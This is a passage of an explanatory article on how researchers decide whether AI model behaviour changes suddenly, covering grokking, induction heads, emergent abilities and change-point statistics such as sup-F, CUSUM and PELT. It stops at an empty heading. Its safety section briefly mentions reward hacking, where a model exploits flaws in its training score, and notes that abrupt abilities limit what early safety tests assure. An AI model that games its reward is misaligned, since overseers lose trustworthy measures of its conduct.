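# Criteria fixed in advance for sudden changes in AI model behaviour

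## What counts as a sudden change in a model's behaviour

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters that are tuned step by step on examples. Researchers study these models by varying one thing, such as the model's size, and recording what the model does. A small variation usually makes a small difference, but sometimes the behaviour appears to jump. For example, a language model may be unable to add three-digit numbers when the next larger model can. Many researchers call such a jump a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as the melting of ice. Others reply that the apparent jump may result from how the answers were scored, or from testing only a small number of models. To settle the matter, both sides need a criterion, a rule for deciding which results count as a sudden change, but researchers currently use several that conflict.

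### The parts of an experiment

The setting is what a researcher varies, such as the size of the model, the number of training steps or the make-up of the training data. The behaviour measure scores what the model does, such as its accuracy on a test. Plotting the measure against the setting gives a curve. A sudden change, in the neutral sense, is any steep change in the measure over a narrow range of the setting.

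Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round to 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It trained on half of all the possible equations and was tested on the other half. Here the setting is the number of training steps, and the behaviour measure is accuracy on the test equations. Within 1,000 steps the network answered nearly all its training equations correctly, but its accuracy on the test equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

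Every such run depends partly on chance, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Power and colleagues used three seeds for most of their experiments and seven for one. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled runs with ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The fifty runs gave mostly similar results. Two of them, both at the largest size, differed from the rest in accuracy and had spikes in their training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), so training only one of those two would have given a wrong picture of models that size.

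Researchers need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to find out when a change happened. Each PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints, which are close together in the first 1,000 steps and then 1,000 steps apart up to step 143,000.

An intervention is a change that the researcher makes on purpose while holding everything else fixed, and the dose is the strength of that change. Power and colleagues varied the amount of training data. In one task, combining permutations of five objects, they trained a network on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations. Within that range, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to success on the held-back equations by 40 to 50 per cent. They also tried weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. It more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other interventions.

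### Four shapes a curve can take

In a step, the measure has one value below some point of the setting and another above it, with nothing in between. A steep S-curve resembles a step but passes through every intermediate value. Its usual formula is f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x−c))), where c is the midpoint and k the steepness. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes a distance of about 4.4/k, so a large enough k makes the curve as narrow as one likes, but it never becomes a step. In a change of slope, a flat line begins to climb at a definite point, without a jump in value. A smooth rise has no special point.

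Suppose two neighbouring models in a family score 0 and 100 per cent on a test, and the larger took ten times as much computation to train. The invented numbers below show the scores each kind of curve would give at three sizes in between, where nobody trained a model.

| Accuracy (%) at training compute of | 10²² | 1.8 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
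| Steep S-curve | 0 | 1 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Change of slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Smooth rise | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

All four rows match at the smallest and largest sizes, so results from the two trained models can't distinguish between them. Three more models would be enough to reveal a smooth rise, but they would barely help tell the step from the S-curve. Those two differ clearly only at the middle size, where a different seed might well change the score.

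Real studies have often had data about this thin. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but fast-rising S-curve can look discontinuous. When the same study plotted dozens of models on four tasks reputed to show sudden jumps, smooth S-curves appeared. This was partly because of the extra models and partly because the horizontal axis was a general ability score computed from other benchmarks. Curves drawn against raw training compute fitted much worse, probably because different families of models get different amounts of ability out of the same compute. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) states that its verdicts apply only to the model sizes tested, not to the sizes in between.

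A logarithmic time axis can also make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that researchers often use one to show late learning like that in the modular-division experiment. On a logarithmic axis running from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the climb that begins at step 100,000 takes up only the last sixth, whereas on a linear axis it would take up nine tenths.

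### Three findings from 2022

Three papers from a single year did much to spread the language of phase transitions in AI research, and the modular-division experiment comes from one of them. Power and colleagues coined the name grokking for what happens when a network memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, its accuracy on unseen ones rises from chance towards 100 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the step at which test accuracy first reaches some threshold divided by the step at which training accuracy first reaches it. Moving the threshold from 95 to 99 per cent can change this ratio. Power and colleagues found grokking typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all. With more data, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together. For their most dramatic plot, they switched off weight decay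 and trained for longer to emphasise how late the rise can start. Later authors often described grokking in phase-transition terms. According to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they did so without the measurements that would let anyone refute the description.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the internal workings of language models during training. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contain attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues tested for this with repeated strings of random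 tokens, where knowledge of language could not help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token last time and raised that token's probability.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Across models of many sizes, this gain from context stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. The change was absent only in single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues called it a phase change and said it was perhaps like ice melting.

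The co-occurrence across so many models is unlikely to be chance. The exact boundaries of the window are less reliable, since Olsson and colleagues chose them by looking at where the measured gain rose fastest. For their large models they had data from only 15 points in training, a limitation they acknowledged. Even the PolyPythias checkpoints would not help much, because the regular ones are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would contain only one of them.

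The third paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, deals with model size instead of training time. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above it, a qualitative change that they wrote "is also known as a phase transition". In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion for a similar jump, so the critical scale depends more on the model family and its training than on the ability itself. Some of the jumps are supported by very little evidence. On a test of truthful answering, only the largest model in the Gopher family beat chance, so the claim depends on a single model. Wei and colleagues also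 warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual gains look like a jump, an objection that others later developed much further.

### Loose and strict uses of the phrase

Researchers still use "emergence" and "phase transition" in different ways. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) surveyed definitions of emergence in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and found no consensus on a precise one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply "phase transition" broadly to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, and say they do not assume discontinuity. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of how hard to push a model towards preferred answers during training, sets three conditions of its own. The measure must change qualitatively over a narrow range, the outcome must depend on the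 path taken, and results near the boundary must vary with the seed. It calls its physics vocabulary "an organizing framework, not a thermodynamic assertion".

Physicists use a stricter definition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an ever larger system, where the change becomes perfectly sharp. A steep change that stays smooth at every size is a crossover. The three findings from 2022 established steep changes over a limited number of measurements, but none was a test of whether the change becomes perfectly sharp in that limit. The term "sudden change" describes them without deciding whether they are phase transitions or crossovers.

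### Why the criterion matters for safety

Developers run some tests for dangerous abilities before a model's training ends. Suppose they test a model nine tenths of the way through training and find no sign of such an ability. If abilities grow steadily, the result is good evidence about the finished model. But Barez and colleagues argue that if an ability can arrive within a small step of training or scale, testing an earlier checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model, and trends fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones. Olsson and colleagues raised the same worry in 2022, using the example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the score that its training rewards. Their own finding is a mild case of the problem, because in large models the induction-head window falls at around 1 to 2 per cent of training, long before any late test.

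A criterion that is too loose also does harm, because if every steep curve counts as a transition, developers may give up on forecasting abilities that they could have extrapolated from weaker models. *Observational Scaling Laws* reports successful extrapolations of this kind for tasks on Wei and colleagues' list.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Most of the findings above came from researchers who noticed something while looking at curves. Methodologists call this exploratory research. It aims to find patterns and suggest hypotheses, and it works best when researchers are free to try many measures and ways of plotting them. Confirmatory research starts from a precisely stated hypothesis and deliberately restricts that freedom. In *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) add that the data used to test a hypothesis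 should at least differ from the data that suggested it.

Finding the induction-head window by searching for the fastest rise, for example, was exploratory. A confirmatory study would write down the window and the smallest rise that counts, then train new models and check whether a large enough rise occurs in that window. Olsson and colleagues took a small step towards this when they trained some small models on a different dataset and saw the change develop in the same way.

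Researchers sometimes present an exploratory result as a confirmatory one. Lange and colleagues describe this as "hypothesizing after results are known", which can come from hindsight bias as easily as from dishonesty and raises the risk that a finding is a false positive. They consider both kinds of research essential, but judge that most published studies of statistical methods are exploratory, including some presented as confirmatory. *Position* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about empirical research in machine learning. The parallel distinction for sudden changes is between a post hoc label, a claim whose criterion the researcher chose after seeing the data, and a pre-specified criterion, which someone wrote down beforehand, ideally in a dated public record called a pre-registration.

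### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about which statistic should count as evidence of a sudden change. Some require a jump of a minimum size between neighbouring settings. Bi and colleagues borrow tests from physics that measure how the change behaves as the system grows. *The Viscosity of Logic* relies partly on how much results differ between seeds. Berti and colleagues consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and they want evidence of a new internal mechanism. The same data can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a rise of 60 points between two neighbouring models would satisfy almost any minimum, but a physicist would call it a crossover if it did not become sharper in larger systems.

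The other disagreement is about when the criterion must be fixed. *AllocBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents choose among tools, compares four versions of a task, from an artificial one to one in which the agent's code runs and has lasting consequences. The researchers looked for the version at which agents start committing themselves at first sight. Before collecting the data, they defined this as the first version to show a rise of at least 30 percentage points over the previous one. They chose 30 points because it was about half the total gap in a pilot study and about four times the expected statistical error.

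A criterion fixed in advance can still be flawed. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) originally defined the arrival of an ability as the point where a run reaches half of its own maximum score. This definition failed in one set of models, where an outlier late in training inflated the maximum and so raised the threshold for the whole run. The paper replaced the definition with absolute thresholds and reported the change. Critics of fixing criteria early can fairly say that the flaw only became clear from the data. But readers know that the definition changed because the original was fixed in advance.

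## Change points and minimum jump sizes as the criterion

The most direct way to fix a criterion in advance is to set a minimum jump size, as AllocBench did with its 30-point rise between neighbouring versions of a task. For a long series of measurements, such as the checkpoints of a training run, researchers can choose an algorithm in advance and count any break it finds as a sudden change. Both standards are operational, meaning that they define a sudden change by the procedure that detects it, without any claim about its cause or about what would happen in a larger system.

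There is a good case for this approach. Anyone with the same data can apply the rule and get the same answer, including that no sudden change occurred. The physicists' definition applies to systems that grow without limit, whereas a developer may have five models in a family and no means of training a sixth that is a thousand times larger. An operational rule also suits safety testing. If the rate of harmful answers goes from 5 to 60 per cent between one tested checkpoint and the next, the developer gets no warning, and it hardly matters whether the curve in between was a step or a steep S-curve.

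A threshold fixed in advance can still give false alarms, because measured rates vary by chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50 per cent at two neighbouring levels of difficulty. If a researcher runs ten attempts at each level, the measured rate at the second will be at least 30 points below the first about 13 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts per level, this happens less than once in 50,000 comparisons. AllocBench allowed for this by setting its threshold well above the expected error. The alternative is to build the error into a formal test.

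### A minimum drop between neighbouring settings

Song and Cai (2026) used that approach in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. They studied language agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, to find out whether success falls gradually or abruptly as a task gets harder. Their agents worked in simulated environments that recorded the true state of the world after every step. In the main environment, StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to complete a sequence of subgoals. Song and Cai varied the state size, which is the number of rooms, containers and items to track, and the state dependency, which is the number of preconditions that tie each subgoal to the current state of the world.

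Their definition of a "finite-grid phase transition" has three conditions. Let p(s) be the success rate at state size s, and let s⁻ be the next smaller size tested. The transition is at the smallest tested s for which

p(s) ≤ α, p(s⁻) ≥ β and p(s⁻) − p(s) ≥ δ.

The criterion is met when success was still high at the previous size, is low at this one, and fell by at least δ between the two. A matching definition covers state dependency. Song and Cai say that they use "phase transition" only for the grid they tested and make no claim about what happens as the system grows without limit.

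The main experiment covered 16 cells, pairing state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. In each cell the agent made 100 rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, of up to 40 steps each. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. At each step, one call to the model chose an action, one updated a written record of the world, and one checked the action but could not change it.

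For each pair of neighbouring cells, the null hypothesis was that the true drop in success is 30 points or less. Song and Cai required evidence against it at the 1 per cent level, using the statistic

T = (p̂₁ − p̂₂ − 0.30) / √( p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/n₂ ).

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rollouts. The values p̃₁ and p̃₂ are the pair of rates exactly 30 points apart that best fits the results. A drop passes if T exceeds 2.33.

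Suppose success falls from 90 to 45 per cent with 100 rollouts in each cell. The best-fitting pair of rates 30 points apart is about 84.9 and 54.9 per cent, so the standard error is 0.0613 and T is 0.15/0.0613, or about 2.45. The drop passes narrowly. With 46 successes in the second cell instead of 45, T would be 2.29 and the drop would fail. With 50 rollouts per cell, a fall from 90 to 45 per cent gives a standard error of 0.0867 and a T of about 1.73, well below the cut-off. Success would have to fall to 38 per cent to pass. From a starting point of 90 per cent, the 30-point criterion therefore requires an observed drop of 45 points with 100 rollouts per cell and 52 points with 50. Because the required drop depends on the number of rollouts, researchers should fix that number when they fix the 30-point threshold.

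A four-by-four grid also has 24 neighbouring pairs, and each pair tested adds a chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tested all 24, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, would raise the cut-off to about 3.34, and a fall from 90 to 45 per cent would no longer pass. Song and Cai report that their main conclusions hold after a correction of this kind, which is plausible given their results. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. Its success rate must therefore have fallen by at least 50 points either between sizes 5 and 10 or between sizes 10 and 20, which gives a T of at least about 4.4.

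The formula behind these figures treats the 100 rollouts in a cell as independent, but they may not be, because they came from ten types of task with ten variants each. If variants of the same type tend to succeed or fail together, the rollouts contain less information than 100 independent ones would. This could easily overturn a borderline result like the fall from 90 to 45 per cent, but is much less likely to overturn a fall from 100 to 0.

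Song and Cai also compared when the agent's record of the world became mostly false with when the agent first tried an invalid action. Across three environments and two models, the record failed first in 71 to 78 per cent of the collapsed runs near the boundary, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 per cent. The median lead was two steps. For Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, the record's average accuracy fell from 84 per cent three steps before the first invalid action to 68, then 51, then 39. Accuracy within a run therefore seems to fall gradually, even though final success drops abruptly from one setting to the next. However, an average over dozens of runs could show a gradual fall even if each agent lost track all at once, at slightly different moments.

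### The spacing of the grid

A more serious problem is that the size of a drop between neighbours depends on how far apart they are. Suppose two researchers apply the same rule to the same agent, whose success rate falls in a straight line from 100 per cent at size 10 to zero at size 20. The first tests only sizes 10 and 20 and sees a drop of 100 points, while the second tests every size from 10 to 20 and sees ten drops of 10 points each, with no sudden change.

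The 30-point rule therefore limits how wide a fall can be, measured in grid steps. A straight-line fall from 100 per cent to zero passes if it takes fewer than about 3.3 steps. For the S-curve with steepness k, the largest drop between settings a distance d apart is tanh(kd/4). This drop exceeds 30 points when the curve falls from 90 to 10 per cent in fewer than about 3.5 steps. Only a true step passes on every grid, because any smooth curve fails the rule when the grid is fine enough.

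The sizes in Song and Cai's main grid double each time, so the gaps are 5, 10 and 20 units wide. If success had declined in a straight line from 100 per cent at size 5 to zero at size 20, it would have been 67 per cent at size 10, and the next drop would have been 67 points, which passes the test easily. The main grid therefore can't rule out a steady decline over 15 units. Song and Cai also ran a finer scan over state size with the dependency held at 1, which placed Haiku's transition at 14.04. The same procedure gave 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 15.56 for GPT-4o and 18.94 for GPT-4o mini. These figures locate the fall and show that its location varies by model. They are not evidence that the fall is sharp, because a straight-line decline would also cross any given threshold at a definite point.

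How much the spacing of tests matters depends on the purpose of the claim. A developer who tests a model at fixed intervals, and makes decisions only then, has good reason to define "sudden" relative to that interval. A steady rise that starts and finishes between two tests gives no more warning than a true step. But Song and Cai wanted to distinguish a gradual build-up of errors from a limit on how much state the agent can maintain, so the verdict should not depend on which sizes they happened to test. A rule that specifies a width in the units of the setting avoids this problem. For example, it could require a fall from above 80 to below 20 per cent within three units of state size. State size is a whole number, so the rule can be checked at every size. Training compute has no such natural unit, so a researcher would have to choose a width and justify it.

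### Choosing where to look

Song and Cai ran a pilot to choose the environment for their confirmatory experiments. They tested two models in each candidate environment, varying state dependency and running ten rollouts per level. An environment qualified only if success changed steadily in one direction for each model, both models showed the same trend, and each model had at least one drop of 20 points or more between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle met all three conditions.

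Ten rollouts per level is very few. If the true success rate were 50 per cent at two neighbouring levels, a drop of at least 20 points would appear between them a quarter of the time. Requiring a steady trend in both models makes it much harder for an environment to qualify by chance, and the main experiment used far more rollouts. The confirmatory test is therefore good evidence that success drops sharply in StatefulPuzzle, but not evidence of how common sharp drops are, because Song and Cai chose an environment whose pilot had already shown one.

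Two details weaken this objection. Song and Cai used the pilot to select environments with drops along state dependency, but the large drop in the main experiment was along state size, which the pilot did not vary. GraphNav and ToolDAG, the two environments that did not qualify, also went from high success to complete failure when Song and Cai mapped them, though along boundaries of a different shape. It would still be better to choose environments for reasons unrelated to the shape of their curves and report how many pass.

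### Testing for a break at an unknown position

With dozens of measurements in a series, comparing neighbours wastes most of the data. Change-point methods compare everything before a position with everything after it. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2026), in *Change point model*, an introduction for researchers in psychology, start from the simplest version, a single shift in the mean:

y(t) = b₁ + noise for t < τ, and y(t) = b₂ + noise for t ≥ τ.

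The series y varies around the level b₁ up to the change point τ and around b₂ from then on. In their example, a researcher records a child's impulsivity every day for 28 days before the child starts medication and for 32 days afterwards. The researcher knows where any change should be, so an ordinary test will do. The test first measures how far the observations lie from a single overall mean, as a sum of squares SS₀. It then measures how far they lie from two separate means, one for each side of the split, as SS₁. With n observations, the test statistic is

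F = (SS₀ − SS₁) / (SS₁/(n − 2)).

A large F indicates that two means fit much better than one. In large samples with no real change, F exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

A researcher studying a training run rarely knows the position of a change in advance. The natural solution is to compute F at every possible position and take the largest value, known as sup-F. But the largest of many values is bigger than a typical one, even in pure noise, so a cut-off of 3.84 is too lenient. The standard theory cannot supply a better one because, as Hamaker and Hoekstra explain, τ could be anywhere if the two means are equal, and the usual tests were not designed for a parameter that has no meaning under the null hypothesis.

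In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews worked out cut-offs for tests that search a series for a break at an unknown position. Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the table. The original cut-offs for testing eight parameters at once were too low, so a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gave them 8.4 per cent of the time. For a shift in one parameter, with a search over the middle 70 per cent of the series, the corrected 5 per cent cut-off is 8.68. For a single position at the midpoint, the same simulations give 3.79, close to the exact value of 3.84. With the search, a cut-off of 7.12 gives false alarms in 10 per cent of unchanging series, so a cut-off of 3.84 would give them in far more.

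A Bonferroni correction would be too strict here. In a series of 100 points, the middle 70 per cent contains about 70 possible split positions, and testing each at 5 per cent divided by 70 gives a cut-off of about 11.5. But splits at neighbouring positions use nearly the same data, so they give far fewer than 70 separate chances of a false positive. Andrews's cut-offs account for this overlap. Comparing models by a penalised score raises the same issue. The Akaike information criterion adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, but Hamaker and Hoekstra cite a derivation by Ninomiya in which the penalty for a change point at an unknown position is 6.

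The cut-off also depends on how much of the series the researcher searches. In Andrews's table, it is 7.87 for the middle half and 9.71 for the middle 90 per cent. The search must leave out the ends because a mean of two or three points is too unreliable for comparison. The manual for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata, repeats Andrews's recommendation to cut 15 per cent from each end when there is no better information. This default would be a poor choice for many training runs. With evenly spaced checkpoints, for example, it would leave out the whole induction-head window in large models. Researchers therefore need to choose the search range before they look at the data and state their reason for it.

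Two further conditions often fail in AI experiments. The first is that random deviations are independent from one checkpoint to the next. Successive checkpoints are the same network at slightly later stages of training, so deviations tend to persist, which can look like a shift in level unless the test corrects for it. The second is that scores have no gradual trend. If eight checkpoints score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 per cent, splitting them in the middle gives means of 25 and 65 and an F of 19.2, far above the threshold of 8.68. The test correctly rejects a constant mean, even though the scores rise steadily with no sudden change.

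Hamaker and Hoekstra describe a model that handles this case by including a steady trend as well as a shift:

y(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂ × (0 before τ, 1 from τ onwards) + noise.

On the straight line, b₂ is zero at every position, so there is no break. A smooth S-curve would still produce a break, because a line with a jump fits it better than a line without one, though neither fits exactly. A significant break therefore means only that the model with a break fits better than the model without one. If the question is whether the change is a step or a smooth S-curve, the step has to be tested against the S-curve.

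### CUSUM and the learning of grammar

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older and simpler way to locate a shift. It subtracts the overall mean from every observation and keeps a running total of the differences:

S(t) = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (yₜ − ȳ).

CUSUM keeps a running total of each observation's deviation from the overall mean. If the level never changes, the total wanders around zero. If the level rises partway through, the total falls while the observations are below the mean and climbs back once they are above it. The turning point is the estimated change point. Engineers also run versions of CUSUM as data arrive, to raise an alarm as soon as a process shifts.

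The running total S(t) depends on D(t), the difference between the mean after position t and the mean before it. In a series of length n, the size of S(t) equals the size of D(t) multiplied by t(n − t)/n. This weight is largest in the middle and shrinks towards the ends, where one of the two means is calculated from very few observations. The F test, in effect, uses the square root of the same weight. Without any weight, chance would make the largest difference more likely to fall near the ends. In a series of 20 independent observations, the standard deviation of D(t) due to chance is 2.3 times as large for a split after the first observation as for a split in the middle.

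In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 grammatical categories, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. At each checkpoint, they computed the gap in surprisal (how improbable a sentence is under the model) between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used two detectors to find when the gap opened up, the unweighted CUSUM and one from *ruptures*, a software library for change-point detection.

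The two detectors often disagreed badly. For wh-islands, a kind of question that English grammar forbids, CUSUM put the change at step 350 of 30,800 and the library put it at step 9,750. For another forbidden construction, the complex noun phrase island, CUSUM put the change at step 28,000 and the library again put it at 9,750. Manna and colleagues list 23 categories in which the model ended up preferring the ungrammatical sentences. In seven of these, CUSUM chose step 350, among the first checkpoints, while the library never chose a step before 3,450. CUSUM's change points cluster near the ends of the run, as one would expect from an unweighted statistic.

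Manna and colleagues adopted CUSUM as their main method because it separated their groups of categories more clearly and picked up both early and late changes. They could only know this after seeing the results. With CUSUM, the categories in which the model corrected an early mistake changed at step 20,367 on average, compared with step 7,351 for those it got right from the start. With the library's method, the averages were 6,994 and 6,234, which are almost the same. Whether there was a difference in timing to report therefore depended on the choice of method.

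Manna and colleagues' broader finding doesn't depend on either detector. In 24 of the 67 categories, the average gap favoured the ungrammatical sentences in both the first 30 per cent of checkpoints and the last 30 per cent. In no category did the average switch from favouring the grammatical sentences to favouring the ungrammatical ones. This is decent evidence that many of the model's preferences form early and persist, though one training run can't show whether models trained from other seeds would keep the same wrong preferences. It is much weaker evidence for the critical phase they propose, culminating around steps 5,000 to 7,000, because that timing depends on detectors whose results differ by thousands of steps.

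### Penalties and the number of breaks

A series may contain several breaks, and then a researcher needs a way to decide how many. More breaks always improve the fit, up to the absurd point where every observation has a segment to itself. Penalised segmentation prevents this by charging a fixed price for each break. It looks for the set of breaks that minimises

(squared deviations from the mean within each segment, added up over all segments) + (penalty × number of breaks).

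PELT ("pruned exact linear time") is a fast algorithm that finds the exact minimum. It moves through the series from left to right, and at each position it finds the lowest-cost way to divide everything up to that point. To do this, it tries each earlier position as the last break and adds the cost of the final segment to the lowest total already stored for that position. It also discards any earlier position whose total is now too high for it ever to be the best last break again. This pruning keeps the running time roughly proportional to the length of the series when breaks keep occurring along it.

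The minimum is exact, but it is exact only for a given penalty. The straight-line series from 10 to 80 per cent shows how much this matters:

| Penalty per break | Breaks that minimise the total |
|---|---|
| Above 3,200 | 0 |
| 550 to 3,200 | 1 |
| 250 to 550 | 2 |
| 50 to 250 | 3 |
| Below 50 | 7 |

A researcher who chooses the penalty after seeing the data can report almost any number of breaks in a series that has none.

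Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, analysed about 253,000 posts and comments about AI from education forums on Reddit. They sorted these into 17 topics and tracked each topic's monthly share from November 2022 to April 2026. PELT found no break at any penalty they tried, from 5 to 50. They also used two methods that need the number of breaks set in advance. Binary segmentation splits the series at the best point and then splits the pieces, while dynamic programming finds the best set of exactly k breaks. When set to find one break, both returned July 2024. When set to find two, they added September 2023, and they kept returning the requested number of breaks, up to five.

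Yüce and colleagues settled on two breaks and named the three resulting periods the detection crisis, the enforcement surge and the practical turn. They rejected a third break, in December 2024, because it looked like a seasonal spike. They report PELT's result and interpret it as a sign that the discussion drifted gradually. On that reading, the two dates are convenient markers in a continuous change. The agreement between the two methods would then not be evidence of a sudden change, because both had to return the requested number of breaks and both minimised the same objective function.

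PELT's result may not show gradual drift either, because the effect of a penalty depends on the units of the data. If Yüce and colleagues entered the monthly shares as fractions between 0 and 1, even their smallest penalty, 5, was too high for the squared-deviation cost. If all 17 shares had jumped by five percentage points overnight, halfway through the 42 months, adding a break there would have reduced the total cost by only about 0.45, less than a tenth of that penalty. PELT would have reported no break whether the change was abrupt or gradual. (They also ran PELT with another cost function, to which this arithmetic does not apply.) The penalty therefore has to be not only fixed in advance but also low enough for the algorithm to detect a break worth finding. A researcher can check this beforehand by planting an artificial break of the smallest interesting size and confirming that the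 algorithm finds it.

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, handled the penalty more carefully, by testing how much it affected the results. The study made more than 200 scheduled observations of Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post and reply to one another, in April and May 2026. Kopteva chose the penalty with a standard score that weighs fit against the number of segments, then repeated the search with one penalty about 1.7 times smaller and another about 1.7 times larger. One measure was the similarity in meaning among posts in the same sample. As the penalty increased, the number of breaks in this measure fell from 22 to 12 to 5. For a second measure, the movement of the average meaning from one sample to the next, it fell from 17 to 5 to 3.

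The number of breaks falls by three quarters over this modest range of penalties, so it is not a property of the platform. The five breaks that remain at the largest penalty are the best supported, but Kopteva treats even these as candidates. Before calling one a real transition, Kopteva would want a second, independent measure of the posts to change at the same time, and the difference to last for several observations on either side.

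The same study shows that how researchers prepare a series can affect the patterns they find in it. After Kopteva removed a straight-line trend from the similarity measure, it seemed to oscillate. Samples taken roughly five or six days apart tended to deviate in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.16. When Kopteva subtracted each month's own average instead, the correlation shrank to −0.003 and the oscillation disappeared. The search for breaks used the detrended series, so some of the candidate breaks might also move or vanish if the series were prepared differently. A complete operational criterion would therefore specify how to prepare the series, along with the algorithm, cost function, search range and penalty.

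## Growth with system size as the criterion

Researchers apply minimum jump sizes and change-point tests to a system of one size. Physicists look at how the curve changes as the system grows, because a phase transition, unlike a crossover, keeps getting narrower. The two can look identical at a single size, so a steep curve there is weak evidence of a phase transition.

Suppose each switch on a panel turns on with a probability that follows a steep S-curve as some setting increases. If the switches are independent, the average share that is on follows the same curve whatever the panel's size, so the change is a crossover, however steep. If each switch tends to match its neighbours, the change may happen over a narrower range of the setting as the panel gets larger, and the curve may approach a step. Data from one panel couldn't distinguish the two cases.

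Even the matching switches give a smooth curve in a finite panel, because the average combines a finite number of smooth terms. Since nobody can measure an infinite system, physicists study several sizes and extrapolate, a method called finite-size scaling. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) point out in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models* that this method is attractive because the location of a true phase transition doesn't depend on anyone's choice of metric or threshold. Results under the 30-point rule do depend on such choices.

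### A chain of tests

Bi and colleagues describe finite-size scaling as a series of tests, any of which can fail. The researcher first chooses a size variable and an order parameter, a number that distinguishes the two regimes. The order parameter should change more sharply in larger systems. Next, a statistic called the Binder cumulant should show that systems of all sizes share one transition point. The researcher then checks whether fluctuations near this point keep growing with size or level off. Only if the system passes all these tests does the researcher ask whether the transition is first-order, with a jump like melting ice, or continuous, like the gradual loss of magnetisation in a heated magnet.

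For an order parameter m, the Binder cumulant is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over repeated measurements. Take a magnet whose magnetisation m is positive when most of its atoms point up and negative when most point down. When the magnet is cold, m is either +a or −a, with equal probability. Then ⟨m²⟩ = a² and ⟨m⁴⟩ = a⁴, so U = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. When the magnet is hot, m is the sum of many nearly independent contributions and follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A Gaussian with variance s² has ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3s⁴, so U = 1 − 3s⁴/(3s⁴) = 0.

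A larger magnet's curve is closer to 2/3 on the cold side and closer to 0 on the hot side, so it must cross a smaller magnet's curve. At a phase transition, unlike at a crossover, the curves for all sizes cross at nearly the same temperature, because the distribution of m there has the same shape at every size.

The usual measure of fluctuations is the susceptibility, the size of the system times the variance of m. For n independent switches that are each on with probability p, the share that is on has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the susceptibility is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 for any n. At a phase transition, units are correlated over longer distances as the system grows, and the peak of the susceptibility grows without limit.

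### Grokking put through the chain

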